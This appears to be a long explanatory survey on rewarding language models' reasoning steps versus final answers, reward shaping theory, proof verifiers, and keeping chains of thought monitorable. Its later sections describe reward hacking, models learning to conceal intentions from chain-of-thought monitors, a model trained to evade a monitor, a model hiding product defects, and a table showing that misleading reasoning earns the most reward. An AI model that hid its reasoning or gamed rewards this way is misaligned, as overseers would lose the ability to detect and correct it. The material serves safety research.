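In their summary, Uesato and colleagues compare the best trace error from reinforcement learning directly on final answers, 12.4%, with 3.8% from their best process-based method. The 12.4% applies only to models that started from a prompt. A model that first imitated worked solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7%, about as low as any model trained with step labels. So the gap depends more on whether a model ever learned from sound solutions than on which reward it was trained with last.

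The measurements are also noisy. Two people rated each of about 200 solutions per model. For the model at 12.4%, both raters found a mistake in 2.1% of the solutions, and at least one found a mistake in 22.8%. For the model at 3.8%, those figures were 0.5% and 7.1%. The first model did worse on both measures, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Some trace errors are more serious than others. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day. In a solution the researchers picked as a bad case, the model calculates six masks a day, writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubles this to 12 for two days. The arithmetic is right, but the nonsensical wording would confuse a student. Nina's mistaken method is a more serious fault.

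### An outcome reward model that checked steps

The results for reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model (ORM) complicate the case for step labels. The ORM was trained only on final answers, yet using it to train a prompted model brought trace error to 5.5%, less than half that of the model trained directly on final answers.

Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions after each step agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

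Outcome labels were therefore enough to get mostly sound steps, provided they were used to train a reward model that reads the whole solution. RLVR instead uses a program that checks the final answer against an answer key. The program is more accurate about the answer than any ORM, but its reward doesn't depend on the steps, so the move to exact checkers may have removed some accidental process supervision.

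Sound steps also helped when a model could decline to answer problems where a reward model gave its best solution a low score. When the model trained on worked solutions declined 30% of the problems, its error on the rest fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The outcome-based model's error fell threefold, possibly because unreliable steps give a reward model less information for judging a solution.

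### Rewards that give no credit for influencing the judge

There is also a safety argument for process supervision, which doesn't depend on maths scores. An assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues point out that if people instead judge each action on its own merits, an action gets no reward for its effect on later ratings, so training gives the assistant no incentive to steer users in this way.

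In their reinforcement learning against a PRM, each step was a separate episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step and continued from the one the PRM scored highest. In the process version of GRPO described in *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, a token's credit includes the rewards of all later steps, so an early action that leads the judge to give higher rewards later would still be reinforced. Progress rewards have the same weakness because they reward anything that raises the chance of a good outcome, including influence over whoever decides what counts as good.

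### Picking solutions to harder problems

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more step labels and a harder set of competition problems called MATH. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4 into a PRM using human step labels, which they released as PRM800K. They also trained an ORM on final answers. A fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model chose one. The PRM chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

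This comparison was confounded because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The human labels went mostly to wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had scored highly, while the ORM learned from a random sample about ten times as large. So the researchers ran a controlled version, training smaller reward models on identical solutions and varying only the supervision, with the large PRM standing in for human labelers. One series learned from the large PRM's step labels, another from its labels for whole solutions, and another from a check of the final answer. When each reward model chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels worked clearly better than final-answer checks, because the large PRM could penalize solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

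Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to the fact that they locate the first mistake in an incorrect solution. They add nothing to an outcome label when the solution is fully correct. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so learning only that another one failed is of little use compared with learning where it failed.

The researchers also claimed a benefit for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Process supervision rewards a chain of thought that people endorse instead of treating good results as a stand-in for good behavior. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, and developers under competitive pressure may refuse to accept it. Here the safer method performed better, so the tax was negative. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced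 the work, limited that claim to maths and left open how far it would apply in other domains.

The experiments support only the narrower claim that step labels make a better judge. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning for later, so the model that wrote the solutions never received a reward from the PRM. They predicted, but did not test, that a model trained against the PRM would reason in ways people endorse. They also scored the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% does not measure trace error.

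### What later results changed

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made the argument from the negative tax much weaker. If outcome rewards alone can produce high scores in competition maths, a developer doesn't need step labels to compete on accuracy. Uesato and colleagues saw trace error go from 11.4% to 12.1% when outcome training followed imitation, a change too small to distinguish from noise. But Wen and colleagues later found that sound reasoning became more common during outcome-only training.

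Neither early study is therefore a good guide to what a current reasoning model needs to score well. The distinction between a right answer and a sound solution has held up better, and so has PRM800K, which researchers still used as training data in 2026. If outcome rewards already produce high scores, the reason to add a step reward is to change which high-scoring solutions a model learns to produce. Reinforcement learning researchers showed why some step rewards can't do this long before language models existed.

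### Why a progress reward leaves the best behavior unchanged

Extra rewards can easily backfire. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) recounts an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles near the start and collected the reward again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid such problems. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pay

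$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Here it is 1, so that all rewards count fully. A cyclist who returns to where he started now gains nothing, because he loses on the way back whatever he gained on the way out.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up these rewards over an attempt that passes through situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

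$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on anything the model does. If the final potential is zero, and the shaping rewards have weight $w$, a policy $\pi$ with average outcome reward $J(\pi)$ gets

$$J_\Phi(\pi) = J(\pi) - w\,\Phi(s_0).$$

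Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking can't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* why the final potential has to be zero. Suppose one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward but a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so training favors the ending with no reward. A learned scorer that gives a high score to any finished answer that looks convincing would have this effect unless the developer resets it to zero at the end.

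The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues are also differences in potential, where $\Phi$ is the chance of a right answer. Their final potential is the outcome reward $R$ instead of zero, so the total is $(1+w)R - w\Phi(s_0)$. This only rescales the outcome and does not change the ranking, which is consistent with the result of Jia and colleagues.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving the potential during training without biasing the learner towards a worse policy. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that keep an estimate of each action's value, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. The potential can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good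 it is.

### A sound route and a shortcut

Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem by a sound route, which earns the outcome reward 80% of the time, or by an unsound shortcut, which earns it 90% of the time. This is the case that Wen and colleagues' theorem excludes by assumption. Let the starting potential be 0.85, with the final potential set to zero. The average rewards are then:

| Reward | Sound route | Shortcut |
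|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Outcome plus shaping, weight 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Outcome plus shaping, weight 10 | −7.70 | −7.60 |
| Outcome plus soundness bonus of 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Outcome plus soundness bonus of 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The shortcut stays ahead by 0.10 at any shaping weight. A developer might try to favor the sound route by setting its potential to 5 after the first step. At weight 1, that step would then add 4.15, but the last step would subtract 5, so the total would still be −0.85. With the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, the shortcut's lead grows to 0.20 at weight 1.

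A soundness bonus doesn't cancel when the two routes are compared, so the sound route becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds 0.10. If both routes always succeed, as with Nina's two ways of pricing the ribbon, any bonus above zero is enough. This property is the main reason to prefer soundness rewards for someone who wants the reasoning itself to be right, though it is of no use to someone who cares only about results.

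The size of the bonus determines how many failures the model should accept in exchange for sound reasoning. At 0.20, it should prefer a sound route that succeeds 75% of the time to the shortcut that succeeds 90% of the time, and the developer has to decide whether sound reasoning is worth the extra failures. The rule for awarding the bonus matters too. If the model gets it only when the answer is also right, a sound route that succeeds 80% of the time earns $0.8(1+b)$ on average, and the bonus $b$ has to exceed 0.125 for that route to beat the shortcut. If the model gets a bonus for every sound step, it can earn more by adding steps. At 0.02 per step, ten trivial but correct lines earn 0.20. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts or delay their end.

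The same theory can be an argument against soundness rewards, because a mistaken soundness check changes which behavior is optimal, whereas a mistaken potential only slows training. *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent and proves that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change the optimal behavior. It therefore rewards only the quality of the finished task.

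These results also concern the best possible policy, and real training stops well before reaching it. Under GRPO, shaping doesn't change the update at all if the developer sums the shaping rewards over each answer. Every answer to a prompt then loses the same $w\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. For shaping to speed up learning, the developer has to credit the steps separately. But the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average step reward from every step, so a solution's total depends on how many steps it has, and the guarantee no longer holds exactly. *TACO* (2026), on training agents to use tools, acknowledges this and uses the theorem to support the form of its step reward, without claiming the guarantee for the whole training method.

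### A small test of mixed rewards

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied the mixture directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The total was $\lambda$ times the process reward plus $1-\lambda$ times the outcome reward:

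| Process weight $\lambda$ | Right answers (%) | Valid traces, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.73 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 61.10 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 57.40 | not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.30 | not reported |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75 | 18 |

The process-only model's share of right answers was about ten points higher than the outcome-only model's. With 1,319 test questions, chance in which questions were chosen would rarely produce a gap that large. But each row is a single training run, and the researchers call the differences indicative, since another run with a different random seed might score several points higher or lower. The dip at $\lambda = 0.1$, which they attribute to conflicting signals, calls for even more caution.

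The results for reasoning don't support step rewards in the way the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the process-only model produced more valid steps, yet it had the fewest valid traces, 10 of 45, compared with 18 for the outcome-only model and 25 for the untrained one. It also had the lowest share of steps matching the reference, 64% against 77% for outcome-only training, although it was rewarded for matching them. Its solutions were the longest and often contradicted themselves. Adding a 10% outcome reward raised the number of valid traces to 27. With so few questions, the difference between 10 and 18 could well be chance, but the difference between 10 and 27 is less likely to be.

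A step that matches a reference calculation isn't necessarily sound. If the check compares only the resulting number, Nina's ribbon step would pass, since 4.50 is the expected value. The process reward also gives the model far more information than the outcome reward, including every intermediate result in the answer key. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that denser feedback helps a very small model get more right answers, but weak evidence about whether step rewards make reasoning sound.

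### When the argument is the result

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to check. It has to show that a statement is true, and a gap in the argument makes it invalid even if the last line is correct. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) took up this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* at DeepSeek, which had dropped PRMs when it built R1. They report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and tend to accept other people's flawed proofs as valid.

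To address this, they trained a *verifier*, a language model that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, and the verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its own score and $s$ is the expert's. But the verifier could still get full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and making up the problems it listed. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

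The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof generator, which had to submit both a proof and an assessment of that proof. Apart from a check of the format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}.$$

The first part of the reward is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high when the generator's own score matches the verifier's and the generator gives sound reasons for it. A generator that submits a fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 if it reports the flaw and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. For a proof with minor errors, it gets 0.62 if it reports them and at most 0.50 if it rates the proof as perfect. The generator earns the most reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits.

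As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the team kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the team used meta-verification to confirm the problems it reported. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, avoiding the cost of expert labeling.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, which makes the results more convincing than the team's comparisons with other companies' models on easier problems, where the team's own verifier did the grading. The competition results also required a large search, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each, and up to 16 rounds of revision.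 The team didn't report what the same search would achieve with a generator trained only on final answers, so it's unclear how much of the success comes from rewarding the argument.

Later work has concentrated on the verifier. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that is rewarded for agreeing with experts about what is wrong with a proof, and that accepts a proof only if eight separate readings all accept it. If the readings were independent, a flawed proof with an even chance of passing each one would pass all eight about 0.4% of the time. But a verifier that wrongly rejected a valid proof on 5% of readings would then accept only about two thirds of valid proofs.

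*LeanPRM* (2026) goes back to labeling individual steps. Its labels come from proofs written both in ordinary language and in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check each inference. A proof counts as correct only if the Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. The verifier, a 4-billion-parameter model, then learns through reinforcement learning to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. It is itself trained on outcomes, because its answers are scored against the step labels and every token of a response gets the same credit.

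### Where the reward for a proof falls

By the definitions used so far, *DeepSeekMath-V2* doesn't use step rewards. The generator gets one score for the whole submission, and GRPO spreads it evenly over good and bad steps. Unlike an answer check, though, that score depends on whether the steps are sound. It therefore addresses the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning, but not the problem of assigning credit to individual steps.

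A proof written entirely in Lean has no invalid steps if it compiles, so an outcome reward already guarantees sound reasoning, provided the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Step feedback can still help assign credit to individual steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards for individual tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof. If the third of five tactics fails, the model can get credit for the first two.

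In both kinds of system, the reward applies to an argument the model presents as its finished work. The reward Shao and colleagues used does not cover any exploratory reasoning before the proof, where a model may try bad ideas and abandon them. A developer could grade that reasoning too, but some safety researchers think it is more useful ungraded.

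## The case for leaving the chain of thought unrewarded and reading it instead

A developer who doesn't grade a model's reasoning can still read it. Many safety researchers want to use the chain of thought as evidence of what a model is about to do, and they worry that this evidence will become less reliable if training rewards the text for its content. That concern would remain even if rewarding individual steps raised the model's scores.

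*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. It argues for using an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. The monitor is useful only if the reasoning has high monitorability, meaning a reader can predict relevant properties of the model's behavior from it.

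### Why unrewarded reasoning is informative

Developers train most of what a language model writes to look helpful and harmless, so a reader can't rely on it to show what the model is doing. But under outcome-only training, the chain of thought affects the reward only through the answer it leads to, so leaving out a bad intention doesn't raise the reward. Korbak and colleagues compare the reasoning to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each word. Both can contain things that training would discourage in the answer.

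On hard tasks, a model may also need to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can perform therefore has to pass through the text at some point. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage that avoids detection, involve planning of this kind, but they leave open whether all do. On easier tasks, a monitor has to rely on the model's habit of writing its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to.

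A chain of thought could be necessary and still be unreadable if the model gave ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues believe current models mostly don't do this, because they learned to write from human language. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* is also reassuring, because a model that can't easily control how its reasoning reads should find it harder to hide something from a monitor.

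Reading the chain of thought has already been useful. It has revealed explicit plans to exploit a flaw in the reward or obey a malicious instruction on a website. It has also exposed faulty tests and cases in which a model identified its task as a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. A developer can get similar capability and better monitorability from a smaller model that reasons for longer, but must pay for the extra computation.

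### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model for bad intentions that a monitor spots in its chain of thought can hide the intentions without removing the behavior. The developer would then have the same problem and less evidence of it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. The guidelines, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), propose that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk. They also recommend tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit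 a test environment, and running a live monitor that can pause training when an agent misbehaves. Graders would then penalise the model for its actions without seeing its reasoning, which would remain available as evidence.

These are early guidelines that OpenAI expects to revise, and they cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI has also begun to measure monitorability, the property it is trying to protect. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company does this during training and before deployment. OpenAI has added monitorability results to several models' system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks, and has released evaluation code for other developers. Korbak and colleagues had asked for published results of this kind.

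Korbak and colleagues warn in their position paper that rewarding reasoning for being short, valid, well styled or inoffensive might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They don't call for a ban on process supervision, however, and think it plausible that some forms could make models reason more safely. They say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in alignment. They could not say which rewards on reasoning would do damage.

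### Predicting which rewards do damage

Earlier experiments had given conflicting answers. Some rewards made reasoning much harder to monitor, and others left it readable. In 2026 Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah proposed a way to predict the result before training starts. They split the total reward into two parts,

$$R = R_{\text{output}}(o) + R_{\text{CoT}}(z),$$

where $o$ is the final output and $z$ is the text of the chain of thought. The output reward acts on the computation behind the reasoning, because the model has to do whatever work produces a good result. The reward on the chain of thought acts only on the words. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the words describe the computation reasonably well at the start, and ask whether they still can once the model earns both rewards:

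| Relation of the two rewards | Definition | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that earns a high reward cannot describe the computation needed for a high output reward | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Some text earns a high reward and also describes that computation accurately | No change |
| Aligned | Writing text that earns a high reward forces the model to do computation that improves its output | Improves |

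A reward for reasoning in capital letters, for example, is orthogonal. It changes how the text looks, but the model can still describe any plan, including a plan to cheat.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the predictions on two tasks. In one, a model had to follow a sequence of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The other involved putting a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. They paired each task with different rewards on the reasoning, and used both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version run within the model's prompt. Monitorability collapsed under the rewards they had classed as in conflict and stayed high under the others.

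One of the damaging rewards was a penalty for length. The coin task requires the model to keep a record, and the penalty pushed it into abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. The same penalty could be orthogonal on a task that needs only a few words, so a developer can't classify a reward on reasoning without also considering the task and its output reward.

The conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues think this explains why reasoning stayed readable under pressure in some earlier experiments, since the pressure may have been too weak to overcome the models' tendency to describe what they are doing. This explanation offers limited reassurance, because a training run longer than those experiments could still overcome that tendency.

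The tests are good evidence for the framework on tasks where the researchers knew what computation a high output reward required. In a large collection of programming tasks, a developer may not know which tasks have an exploitable shortcut, or therefore which rewards are in conflict.

### A reward for correct arithmetic

Suppose a program rewards the model for each line whose arithmetic is correct. Nina's solution gets full marks, even for the ribbon line, because 3 + 1.50 is 4.50. The model can accurately write down the mistaken method it used and still earn the reward, so at worst the reward is orthogonal to the answer check. On a longer problem, where the answer depends on every intermediate figure, the reward is closer to aligned, because the model has to calculate the figures correctly to write them, and correct figures make the answer better. Kaufmann and colleagues' example of the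 aligned case is a reward for sound derivations.

Exploratory reasoning could still cause a conflict. A model might solve an equation by trying a rough value and adjusting it when it fails. If the program deducts marks for the failed attempt, the highest-scoring text leaves out a step that the model actually uses. The developer could avoid this by ignoring errors that the model later corrects, or by checking only a final written solution.

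R1's reward for staying in one language was roughly orthogonal to an outcome reward, since a model can usually express the same reasoning in English or Chinese. Its harmlessness reward, which also covered the reasoning, could conflict with an outcome reward on any task where the easiest way to pass was to do something harmful.

### A penalty for admitting a shortcut

Now return to the problem that a sound route solves 80% of the time and a shortcut 90% of the time, and suppose that the model can describe one route while taking the other. The average rewards are:

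| What the model does | Outcome only | 0.20 penalty for admitting the shortcut | 0.20 bonus for text that looks sound | 0.20 penalty for a shortcut found in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sound route and describes it | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Takes the shortcut and admits it | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Takes the shortcut and describes the sound route | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.70 |

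When admitting the shortcut is penalized, the misleading description earns the most reward. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the misleading text never incurs it. The bonus for sound-looking text has the same weakness. A bonus above 0.10 makes the sound route the best choice only if the check can tell which route the model took, and a check that reads only the text may not be able to.

If a shortcut shows up in the output, for instance by making the program fail a hidden test, penalising it makes the sound route the best option. The model also gains nothing by describing the shortcut misleadingly, since the shortcut earns 0.70 whatever the reasoning says. OpenAI's approach has this advantage as long as the grader can recognise the shortcut from the model's actions.

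If a shortcut is so complicated that the model must write it down to carry it out, the model can't take it while hiding it behind misleading text. The penalty for admitting the shortcut and the bonus for sound text would then both favor the sound route. The danger of concealment is greatest for shortcuts that need little written reasoning.

The warning therefore applies to ordinary process supervision in some tasks but not others. If sound reasoning is also the best way to earn the outcome reward, as Wen and colleagues assume for maths, a soundness reward favours text that describes what the model should be doing anyway. If weak tests reward a shortcut more than sound reasoning, the soundness reward conflicts with the outcome reward. This is awkward for supporters of step rewards, because outcome rewards alone do the most harm when they can be exploited, and that is when a correction would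 be most useful.

### Pressure that reaches the reasoning anyway

Leaving the reasoning unrewarded may not be enough to protect it. A model generally uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answer, so training that makes answers look good can change the reasoning too. Drori and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Hadida and colleagues in which concealment learned from rewards on outputs carried over to tasks not used in training.

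Korbak and colleagues also describe slower ways that training can shape the reasoning. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and let it influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings would then pass on their preferences about reasoning, even if its input never includes the reasoning. Developers may also use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that models exploit. Each repair is sensible, but the remaining exploits will tend to be those the monitor missed, and over several training runs this could favor models whose reasoning reveals less.

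Supervised fine-tuning may also put pressure on the chain of thought, which matters here because Uesato and colleagues count imitation of worked solutions as process supervision. A model trained on another model's reasoning may learn to leave out the same things. A commenter on a blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that imitation could also teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, but guesses that the effect is small if imitation comes before reinforcement learning.

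This weakens the idea that unrewarded reasoning is free of pressure, and it gives developers a reason to measure monitorability as well as control what graders see. It is not an argument for grading the reasoning directly.

### When graders see the reasoning by accident

Developers have also broken their own rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training.

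OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in 2026. In some training runs for recent models, the language models that graded transcripts could see the reasoning, and OpenAI discovered this only when it built a system to scan past runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably insignificant, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

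Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer reports that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or about 15 in every million trajectories overall (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip), and the grader penalizes it only there. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and a general monitorability score would hardly change.

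The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model planning a harmful action, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. OpenAI also ran experiments that, with one exception, put more samples under pressure than any released model had, and most of the properties it examined did not change substantially. But different properties may change at different speeds, and those experiments didn't test for rare admissions of bad goals.

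Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the amount of reinforcement learning in these models is a commercial secret. Even 1.5% of it, under very weak pressure, may exceed the training in most published experiments. The reviewer still warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, since spillover from outputs and imitation of earlier models may well matter more.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

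The objection to grading reasoning is strongest when the reward favors particular content. Anwar and colleagues instead reward a chain of thought for how well it predicts the output that follows, whatever that output is. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning and output. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after the reasoning written with it, and let $\bar p_i$ be the average probability of the same output after each of the $n$ pieces of reasoning. The reward for pair $i$ is

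$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts.

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If the reasoning were so vague that the output had a probability of 0.3 after all four, the reward would be zero. The average reward over many attempts estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

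Training on this reward alone could encourage a private code, in which harmless sentences stand for particular outputs. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. They also cap the rewards of the most informative quarter of each group to focus training on improving the rest. The method uses no step labels, answer key or monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade during training.

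The theory comes from an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Let $Y$ be a property the monitor wants to predict, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The best possible monitor gains at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

in accuracy from reading the reasoning $Z$ as well as the prompt $X$, where $I$ is the information that the reasoning carries about that property. If it carries 0.005 nats, a standard unit of information, the gain can't exceed ten percentage points. Information about the output in general is necessary for any gain, but not sufficient. Reasoning might reveal exactly which variable names a program will use and nothing about whether it cheats.

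### How well the method worked

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had deliberately trained to pass visible tests on simple Python problems while evading a monitor. They used hidden tests to identify the programs that really worked. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Before | Information reward alone | With the penalty on changed outputs |
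|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that exploit the visible tests | 86.3 | 10.7 | 26.6 |
| Programs that also pass the hidden tests | 11.2 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
| Exploits the monitor catches | 1.4 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9 | 20.1 | 3.9 |

The information reward alone produced the fewest exploits, but about two thirds of the programs neither exploited the tests nor worked. The full method gave a better balance and reduced the number of exploits that got past the monitor from about 850 to about 170 out of 1,000 programs. Most of the improvement came from the model exploiting the tests less often, because training favored reasoning that already led to correct code. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining exploits.

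A second experiment used a customer-support model that had learned from documents about monitoring to conceal product defects, without any reward on its reasoning. After training with the full method, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations instead of 55.6%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the denials instead of 39.5%. The recovery was incomplete, since the model had denied defects 0.7% of the time before it was given the documents.

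The third test used reasoning that training had shortened to save computation. A language model rated the reasoning on how complete and readable it was. On graduate-level science questions, shortening lowered the rating from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

The method also helped models that no one had tried to damage. On three collections of harmful requests, two different monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a 7-billion-parameter model would respond safely. On one collection, the balanced accuracy of the weaker monitor rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, where 50% is chance. On another, it rose from 61.3% to 66.1%. The model gave unsafe responses to that collection about as often as before, so safer behavior alone can't explain the gain.

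Anwar and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that developers can improve monitorability by training for it, at least in models whose faults the researchers created or could easily provoke. They have not shown that the gains extend to stronger agents with faults that arise naturally, or that the gains last through further training. Their objective also doesn't rule out a model learning to look open while remaining able to conceal things.

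An informative chain of thought can also be unsound. Nina's line about the ribbon could earn a high reward under this method, because a reader who sees 4.50 can predict her final answer just as well as if she had multiplied.

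## Step-level feedback for agents that act in an environment

The steps discussed so far have been lines of reasoning, which a reader can check on the page. An agent's steps also include actions such as clicking a button, editing a file or moving an object, which change the situation it faces at the next step. Whether an action was a mistake often depends on what happens afterwards, whereas a wrong line in a proof is wrong however the proof ends. Feedback on an action can come from its consequences or from someone's judgement of where it seems to lead, and researchers disagree about which to trust.

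### Letting consequences set the reward

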